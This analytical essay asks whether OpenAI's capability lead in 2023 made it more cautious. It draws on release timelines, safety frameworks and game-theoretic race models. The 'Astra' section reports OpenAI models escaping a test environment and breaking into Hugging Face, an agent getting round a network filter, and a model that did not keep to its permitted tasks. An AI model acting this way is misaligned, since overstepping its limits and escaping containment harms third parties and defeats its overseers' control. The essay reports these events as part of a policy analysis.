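| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 237 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 189 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 168 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
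| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |

OpenAI's releases from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 came an average of 96 days apart, compared with 237 days between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Counting smaller models such as o3-mini would shorten the later intervals further.

One would expect this pattern if the lead had slowed OpenAI down, but it also has a good technical explanation. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A lab that can do this will release more versions of a model whether or not rivals are close. The comparison also rests on a single interval that falls entirely within the lead, and even then OpenAI was adding a product or feature roughly every month.

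The next big training run is slightly stronger evidence, because it seems to have started within about three months of the end of the lead. Competition may have led OpenAI to give the run higher priority, but the run may equally have started then because enough chips had arrived.

### The competitor clause

On 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI published a new version of its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It replaced the four risk ratings with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and needs strong safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability creates unprecedented routes to harm and also needs safeguards during development.

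Under a section called "Marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to prove it.

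The argument for the clause is reasonable. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's stricter limits prevent much less harm, while its customers still have requests refused. The clause also requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the other company, which limits how far standards can fall, since two companies that both followed the rule could not keep undercutting each other. But OpenAI's minimum would depend on the least careful company able to build such a model, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism and turned to Max Tegmark for comment. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

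The clause is useful evidence because a lab can invoke it only when a rival has a system as dangerous as its own, which rules out a lab with a clear lead. OpenAI had put in writing something close to the definition of racing pressure, that its safeguards might depend on what competitors did.

OpenAI did not need to use the rule for o3, however. It wrote in the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini that neither model had reached the High threshold in any category.

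### OpenAI's own code red

On 1 December 2025, three years after Google's emergency over ChatGPT, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). He moved people and computing power to ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), autonomous agents.

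OpenAI still had a large commercial lead at the time, with 800 million weekly ChatGPT users to Gemini's 650 million monthly users. But Goldman reported that OpenAI was burning through cash and counting on raising another $100 billion. OpenAI did not relax despite its lead, perhaps because investors expected the lead to keep growing.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. The Verge reported that the company had moved the release up from later in the month (Sun, 2025, *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*). Some employees had reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model further (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*).

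OpenAI denied that the memo had set the release date. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, quoted Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, as saying the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week". She said OpenAI had worked on the model for many months, and other executives said selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. If so, the model existed before the memo, but this is consistent with The Verge's report because OpenAI could still have brought the launch forward. Goldman also reported that Altman had warned staff about Google's resurgence in a memo the week before, so OpenAI may have begun to hurry before he declared the code red.

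On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 four months earlier and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The employees who wanted a delay reportedly wanted a better product, not more safety testing, so this release is weaker evidence that OpenAI cut corners on safety than GPT-4o's was. Simo said that OpenAI only released models once it was confident that staff had followed its safety protocols.

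The alarm was also somewhat exaggerated. Altman soon said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025). As in November 2022, the company reacted to how close it thought a rival was. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the leadership had declared code reds before when it wanted staff to drop lesser tasks and concentrate on one goal.

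OpenAI was also watching Anthropic. Reuters reported, in the June 2026 article that Inside Retail carried, that an update to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had put Anthropic ahead in late 2025, and that OpenAI had responded by moving resources into its own coding product, Codex. Amodei had earlier responded to OpenAI's success with reasoning models by telling his researchers, around late 2024, to concentrate on them. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company behind Chatbot Arena, told Reuters that whenever either company released a model, people now bet that the other would soon follow.

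### Anthropic's new policy and Claude Mythos

Two cases from 2026 are exceptions to this pattern of constant hurry. One involves Anthropic, which had held back the first Claude in 2022.

Anthropic promised in its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its models reached a dangerous level before it had adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and ties any pause to whether Anthropic has a significant lead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company mainly argued that AI risk depends on what every leading developer does, and that if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind and less responsible companies would take its place. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions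 to avoid slowing development*, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had in effect adopted the theory that a lead creates slack, and made having a lead a condition. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's Charter, which promised to stop competing when someone else was ahead. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was less charitable, calling the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Anthropic can also revise its rules so often that they do not bind it very tightly. By 8 July it had reached version 3.4, its fifth edition in under five months, though it described at least some of the revisions as minor.

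On 7 April, six weeks after dropping its promise, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for its best model, Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. *The Deferral Trap* explains that Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers got hold of a similar model.

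Anthropic probably had a capability lead at that point. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Mythos broadly outperformed the company's two-month-old flagship, Claude Opus 4.6, and reproduced a comparison in which it led other models. With a lead, Anthropic risked losing fewer customers by waiting, because they had nothing better to switch to. The lead also made waiting more useful, because withholding a dangerous capability does little good once a rival is selling it.

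But the lead does not seem to have been the reason. Anthropic said the decision did not come from its scaling policy. In the forum discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, readers disagreed about what this meant. One view was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might have limited the release because it had found a specific danger, hacking, and not because it considered the model too powerful in general. On this second reading, which fits the system card better, the company based its decision on its test results.

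Anthropic showed some restraint but did not pause development. Its staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, the day the new policy appeared, and the company went on developing stronger models. By June it was selling Claude Fable 5, which the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the best model available to the public. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed its own policy's deadline for explaining how the new model changed its assessment of the risks.

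By 2026, companies with close competitors were also limiting access to some models. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a notice about an April TIME article, names OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind as another model with access restricted because of fears about its use in biology.

### Astra

The case closest to OpenAI's situation in 2023 began with an accident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts thought the models might have reached the Critical threshold. Under its 2025 rules, OpenAI was supposed to halt development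 of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Earlier in August it had told the public that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship. On 1 September it confirmed that rating for cyberattacks, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The version for everyone else refuses advanced hacking requests.

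The incident seems to have caused the pauses, and the measured danger explains the restrictions on users. A lead over rivals explains neither very well, since on 7 September the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 53 points each. But the restrictions were a fairly small burden for OpenAI, because most customers never ask a chatbot to attack a hardened computer system, and the main release slipped by weeks at most.

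OpenAI made a larger sacrifice when it shelved the next version. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it had permission to work on.

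OpenAI did not have a lead when it decided to give up the release. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and by the end of the month that model had the top score on Artificial Analysis' index, at 58. OpenAI therefore had strong competitive reasons to hurry.

OpenAI's motive may not have been purely concern for others. A senator had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in earlier in September, and businesses would be unlikely to buy an agent that entered systems without permission. Safety and commercial interest were both reasons to delay, as they had been at Google before ChatGPT. OpenAI had also just seen its own models do real damage. Nothing comparable had happened to it in 2023, when the hypothetical dangers it described in GPT-4's system card, including speeding up a race, had not persuaded it to wait another six months.

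## Which explanations fit the evidence

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the best-known version of the model, a lead lets a team be more cautious, and how much more can be calculated. OpenAI's situation in 2023 differed from the model in ways that help in judging explanations for the company's conduct.

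### The race model

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precaution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

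Suppose all the teams can see how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader then chooses a level of precaution s = Δ/e if Δ is smaller than e, and complete precaution if it is larger.

The formula comes from comparing the second team's two options. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. To overtake, it must cut its own precaution to just below s − Δ, and it would then succeed with about that probability. Overtaking isn't worth the risk if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its precaution as high as Δ/e without giving its rival a reason to overtake recklessly.

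With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a precaution level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The second team could overtake by cutting its precaution to 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as from staying behind (0.4 × 0.5). If the gap doubles to 0.4, the leader's precaution rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The leader takes no precautions when there is no gap, and every precaution when the gap is 0.5 or more.

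### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved two versions of their model in which the teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters much more than risk-taking.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all n teams choose a caution level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. In that case the leader's caution depends on its own capability and not on the size of its lead, which it can't see.

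The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance of capabilities is always safest in this model. Private knowledge is usually safer than public knowledge, because only weak teams then take large risks, and they seldom win. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. The last row is an exception, where low enmity and a narrow range of capability make public knowledge safer.

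OpenAI hurried in November 2022 because of a rumour about Anthropic, and might have relaxed if it had known more. This seems to contradict the result about information in *Racing to the Precipice*, but the missing information was about Anthropic's intentions, which the model leaves out. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the model also has each team choose only once, so no team can watch a rival and respond.

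*Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers two firms that can change speed at any time. In that setting, secrecy makes an understanding to go slowly harder to keep, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This setting is the better guide to 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had unreleased models.

### Where OpenAI's case differs

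OpenAI knew how good GPT-4 was but could only guess at Gemini, so it did not know how far ahead it was. The version with private knowledge comes closest to its position. Even knowing the gap might not have reassured it much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries in which the smallest advantage guarantees victory only if there is no technological uncertainty, and the frontrunner's chances worsen as uncertainty grows.

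The race also had no single finish line. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams earn nothing until one of them wins, so a leader that waits loses only some of its lead. But OpenAI earned money from every release, so it lost subscriptions and API revenue each month it held one back.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* handles this better because each firm's profits flow continuously, rising with its own capability and falling with its rival's. When two firms are level and exactly at the limit of what is safe, keeping to the speed of safety research pays better than racing only if racing carries an effective disaster rate of at least (1 − g)(α − β) a year. Here α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If racing made profits grow by 30% a year and safety research moved at half of top speed, the threshold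 would be 15% a year.

The model's numbers don't apply directly to OpenAI, which was ahead of its competitors rather than level with them. But nobody involved in GPT-4's release seems to have thought its risk was anywhere near that high, and when the risk is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium in the model. A profit-maximising company in OpenAI's position would have had little reason to pause in 2023.

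Precaution slowed OpenAI down, but it also helped commercially. Tuning GPT-4 made it both safer and easier to sell, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, precaution only lowers a team's score.

The formula can still be applied roughly, though the result is inconclusive. Suppose complete precaution for GPT-4 meant waiting thirteen months between training and release, the actual seven plus the further six that the forecasters considered. Claude 2, the nearest rival of 2023, was about seven months behind. With an enmity of 1, a leader takes precautions for exactly as long as its lead, so OpenAI would have waited seven months, as it did. With an enmity of about 0.5, it could have waited all thirteen. Nobody has measured OpenAI's enmity, and the seven-month lead is an estimate from later data, so the match with the actual wait is probably a coincidence.

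The Charter suggests how much enmity OpenAI wanted to have towards its rivals. Its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead is close to a promise of zero enmity towards that project. Anthropic was the rival that most resembled such a project, yet a rumour about Anthropic was enough to make OpenAI release ChatGPT earlier. The promise did not formally apply, because publicity was at stake in November 2022, not AGI.

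According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the pressure to race has three parts: a preference for earlier profits, the danger that each lab imposes on others, and the contest between labs. A lead can relieve only the pressure from the contest. A company with no rivals would still prefer earlier profits, and most of the harm from a disaster would still fall on other people.

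### Fear of rivals

*What's your view on "why doesn't OpenAI slow down work on capabilities"*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered several possible answers. OpenAI might fear that DeepMind or some unknown group would build AGI first and less safely. It might be putting revenue ahead of safety, or scaling up its models only where this helped alignment research (the study of how to make AI do what people intend). The last explanation is hard to believe, because OpenAI should then have given its own alignment researchers priority for chips, but managers routinely turned down their requests.

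If OpenAI was afraid of perceived challengers, its release dates should have followed news and rumours about them, however large its lead really was. Several did, including ChatGPT's, which came within two weeks of the rumour about a challenger. In September 2023, OpenAI also reportedly hurried its image features to get ahead of Gemini.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives this explanation some support. In each round of the experiment, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half but raised their risk of a setback at the end. Players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice, and this finding held in every version of the analysis.

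The finding that a lead made players more careful was much less certain. It was statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). It also applied only to players who had just chosen the safe option, and the estimates point slightly the other way for those who had just chosen the unsafe one. The researchers' preregistered hypotheses were about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it, and the data did not support them. The result about leads came from a later exploratory analysis, so it is weak evidence that a lead makes people more careful.

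Fear of Google explains OpenAI's general pace less well. If OpenAI had mainly feared Google, Google's weak public models should have reassured it in spring 2023, but it kept launching products at the same pace. It may have been worried about Gemini, which Google was already training. GPT-4 also came out roughly when OpenAI had planned before ChatGPT's release, even though Google had declared an emergency in the meantime. Fear seems to have moved the dates of particular products by weeks or months without setting the overall pace.

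### Users, investors and Microsoft

A company following commercial incentives would release whatever sold, however far behind its rivals were. It would put off an expensive new model while customers were still queueing for the old one, and when resources were short, it would give low priority to safety work that customers couldn't see. Most of what OpenAI did that year fits this explanation, from its price cuts and apps to the chips the Superalignment team didn't get.

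Schneier and Sanders (2026) apply this explanation to OpenAI and Anthropic in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the companies' founders feared unrestrained corporate AI, but that market incentives co-opted each company in turn. This is an opinion essay, but the history of OpenAI's profit cap, which the company gave up in 2025, supports its argument.

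The usual account of how markets weaken safety does not quite fit OpenAI in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. OpenAI faced little of that risk because no other company could offer a model as good as GPT-4. It still had an incentive to grow, because it needed revenue to pay for chips and had to justify a $13 billion investment to Microsoft. Its capability lead did not reduce that incentive and may have strengthened it by making GPT-4 easy to sell.

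The ARC test and the published forecasts count against a purely commercial explanation, because neither helped sales. ChatGPT was hardly a commercial plan either, since the staff expected few users. Such an explanation is also too easy, because it can fit almost any decision a company makes. It would fit the seven-month wait for GPT-4, which improved the product, but also a shorter wait, which would have brought in revenue sooner.

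### Belief in iterative deployment

If OpenAI sincerely believed in iterative deployment, its stated reason for its releases, one would expect it to have released weaker models before stronger ones, started with small groups, and changed its products in response to what it learned. At times it did all three. ChatGPT came before GPT-4, plugins began with a few testers, and OpenAI switched off web browsing when it went wrong.

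OpenAI's belief that society should adjust to AI gradually does not explain how quickly it released new systems. The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten shortly before GPT-4's release. He argued that if OpenAI wanted gradual adjustment, it would release one system, wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. Instead, ChatGPT came out in November, Microsoft's Bing chatbot followed in February, and GPT-4 was on its way. He thought OpenAI was gradualist only in the sense that it didn't do years of secret research and release the results all at once.

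A policy of learning from releases should have some minimum interval between them, and OpenAI never named one. OpenAI could rightly reply that full adaptation might take decades and that no company could wait for it, but it could still have set a shorter interval.

Many people at OpenAI probably held the belief, and none of this shows that it was insincere. But it matched what the company wanted to do anyway, which makes it hard to test. The best test would be a release decision on which the belief and commercial interest conflicted, and there is no clear example from 2023.

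### Chips and research

OpenAI may have gone as fast as it could. If so, limited supply should have restricted access to GPT-4, and the next big model should have arrived when OpenAI had enough chips or a better method, regardless of what rivals did. The message caps and the month-long halt to new subscriptions support this explanation. So does the timing of OpenAI's next large improvement, o1-preview, which depended on a new reasoning method.

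Manufacturing limits may not fully explain the shortage. According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, a newsletter summary, GPT-4 convinced OpenAI that demand for AI would be practically unlimited. The company then approached every cloud provider, chip manufacturer and energy company it could reach, and almost all of them refused. The newsletter is a weak source and gives no dates. If it is right, OpenAI was trying to speed up after GPT-4, and its suppliers were holding it back.

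The chip shortage can't explain everything either. OpenAI released image input months earlier than Altman had reportedly told developers the chip supply would allow. The shortage also doesn't explain why OpenAI chose to keep ChatGPT free and give its safety researchers few chips, because the company decided how to divide the chips it had.

Unfinished research and a shortage of chips still best explain why OpenAI had not released GPT-5, and commercial motives best explain what it launched in the meantime. Fear of a rival sometimes determined the week or month of a launch. OpenAI's belief in gradual release shows most clearly in who it gave access to first.

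### The case that OpenAI slowed down

The best evidence for restraint is GPT-4, which OpenAI had for seven months before releasing it. Apparently nobody could match the model, and for the last three and a half months ChatGPT gave OpenAI an obvious way to sell it to millions of people. OpenAI spent part of the time on safety work that Nathan Labenz, an outside tester, later judged more favourably than he had at first. It also seems to have waited until 2024 to train its next frontier model.

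A company can rush training and still delay a release, so the seven months OpenAI waited to release GPT-4 are not evidence that it trained the model slowly. During the wait, its researchers could use GPT-4 and plan what came next. If the aim is to give safety researchers more time before dangerous systems exist, slowing research matters at least as much as delaying products.

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post contains a more ambitious defence, which he reconstructed from debates he had heard, without asking OpenAI. The argument is that alignment researchers learn more from strong models than from weak ones, so extra time is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous. If the responsible companies are two years ahead, they can use that lead only once, and researchers would benefit more from two extra years studying systems that could do real harm than from two extra years stopping chatbots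 from saying rude things. Under this argument, OpenAI was right to keep going in 2023 and save its lead.

Alexander thought the plan needed several things to go right, and later events allow a partial check. He doubted that anyone could establish a lasting lead, since rivals had matched OpenAI's earlier models within months. GPT-4 did better than he expected and stayed ahead for almost a year. But the lead was gone by March 2024, long before anyone claimed to have built the dangerous systems OpenAI was supposed to save it for. He also doubted that companies would use a lead for safety instead of lucrative products, and in 2023 OpenAI mostly chose the products. Some alignment researchers had told him that they already had plenty of work to do on existing models, which weakens the argument that time was worth little in 2023.

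He described two related arguments. One is that chips accumulate slowly and visibly, so if researchers find the easy improvements in method early, later progress will depend on hardware and is less likely to be sudden. The other is that an alarming accident might persuade everyone to cooperate, and that it would be better for this to happen years before the real danger than months before.

The argument about accidents has some support from 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that the industry might have to pace AI development. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing down. It is impossible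 to know whether OpenAI's speed in 2023 left more or less time between that alarm and any greater danger.

### The case that it did not

Critics of OpenAI argue that its speed left less time to prepare. Alexander pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, had recently moved their expected date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which cut the time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight. He thought they had overreacted. OpenAI was also not the only cause of the change, so the figures illustrate the worry better than they measure the damage. Alexander concluded that a company could make the future more dangerous by releasing harmless chatbots if they drew money and competitors into the field.

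OpenAI had at least three chances in 2023 to give something up for safety beyond what its products needed. It turned down a longer delay before releasing GPT-4, and it reportedly gave the Superalignment team fewer chips than it had promised. According to Murati, Altman also wrongly told her that GPT-4 Turbo could skip its safety review.

A commentary on Lawfare rejected as implausible the possible defense that Superalignment had become unnecessary, perhaps because OpenAI no longer expected to build anything so powerful. Sutskever and Leike were unlikely to be trying to preserve an obsolete department, because they were among the most accomplished engineers in the field and had skills far beyond safety work.

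OpenAI could also argue that slowing down alone would only have handed the lead to less careful companies. A newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn suggests that this depends on how the leader slows down. In the model, firms racing towards AGI divide their resources between speed and safety. As the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains, more firms make the race riskier, and firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, since a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too.

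OpenAI never made a commitment that its rivals could verify. Altman told the Senate that the company was not training GPT-5, but that was not a commitment anyone could check, so Google had no reason to relax. A verifiable commitment might also have failed, because Google had a search business to protect and the model's result depends on everyone believing the promise. Still, OpenAI was in a better position to make one in 2023 than any lab has been since.

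In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander had similarly asked OpenAI to say exactly what would trigger its stop-and-assist promise, and he set a reminder to check on 1 March 2024. OpenAI does not seem to have published any such triggers by then, and GPT-4's lead ended that week.

The lead does not seem to have slowed OpenAI down. Its one long wait before a release began in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before the public knew that GPT-4 was ahead, and it ended roughly on schedule. After March 2023, when the lead was largest and most visible, OpenAI held back image input for a while, but safety does not clearly explain any comparable delay.

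### One company and one year

If OpenAI knew it had a comfortable lead, its case alone shows that such a lead is not enough to make a lab slow down. But the company seems to have been unsure of its lead, so its case is not a clean test of the theory that leads make labs relax.

The episode is even weaker evidence about the average effect of a lead. A lead might make most labs somewhat more careful without making any of them slow. Detecting that effect at OpenAI would require knowing how it would have behaved in 2023 with a rival close behind. The closest substitute is its later conduct, but by then its chip supply and training methods had also changed.

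OpenAI released only one clearly superior frontier model during the period, so there is one gap between training and release to examine and no complete interval between frontier models. The capability lead coincided with a worldwide chip shortage, a sudden rush of customers and a crisis on the company's board, and one observation is not enough to separate the effects of these four possible causes statistically.

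A fair comparison would follow several labs through periods with and without a lead. For each release, it would need the date main training ended, the time spent on safety tests, and the number of spare chips the lab had. It would also need internal documents showing how close the lab thought its rivals were, since OpenAI reacted more to the perceived distance than to the actual one.

Among other leaders, Google held back LaMDA, and Anthropic held back the first Claude and later Mythos Preview. These cases look more like restraint than OpenAI's conduct in 2023 does, but people know about them because the companies or their employees talked about them. The sample would miss a lab that quietly shelved a dangerous model or quietly released one it should have held back.

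The models would also have to be similarly dangerous. Experts who tested GPT-4 found nothing close to a catastrophe. Mythos and Astra could do much more harm, and their developers restricted them at least partly for that reason. If a lab slows down only when it has both a lead and a model it fears, OpenAI met at most one of those conditions in 2023.
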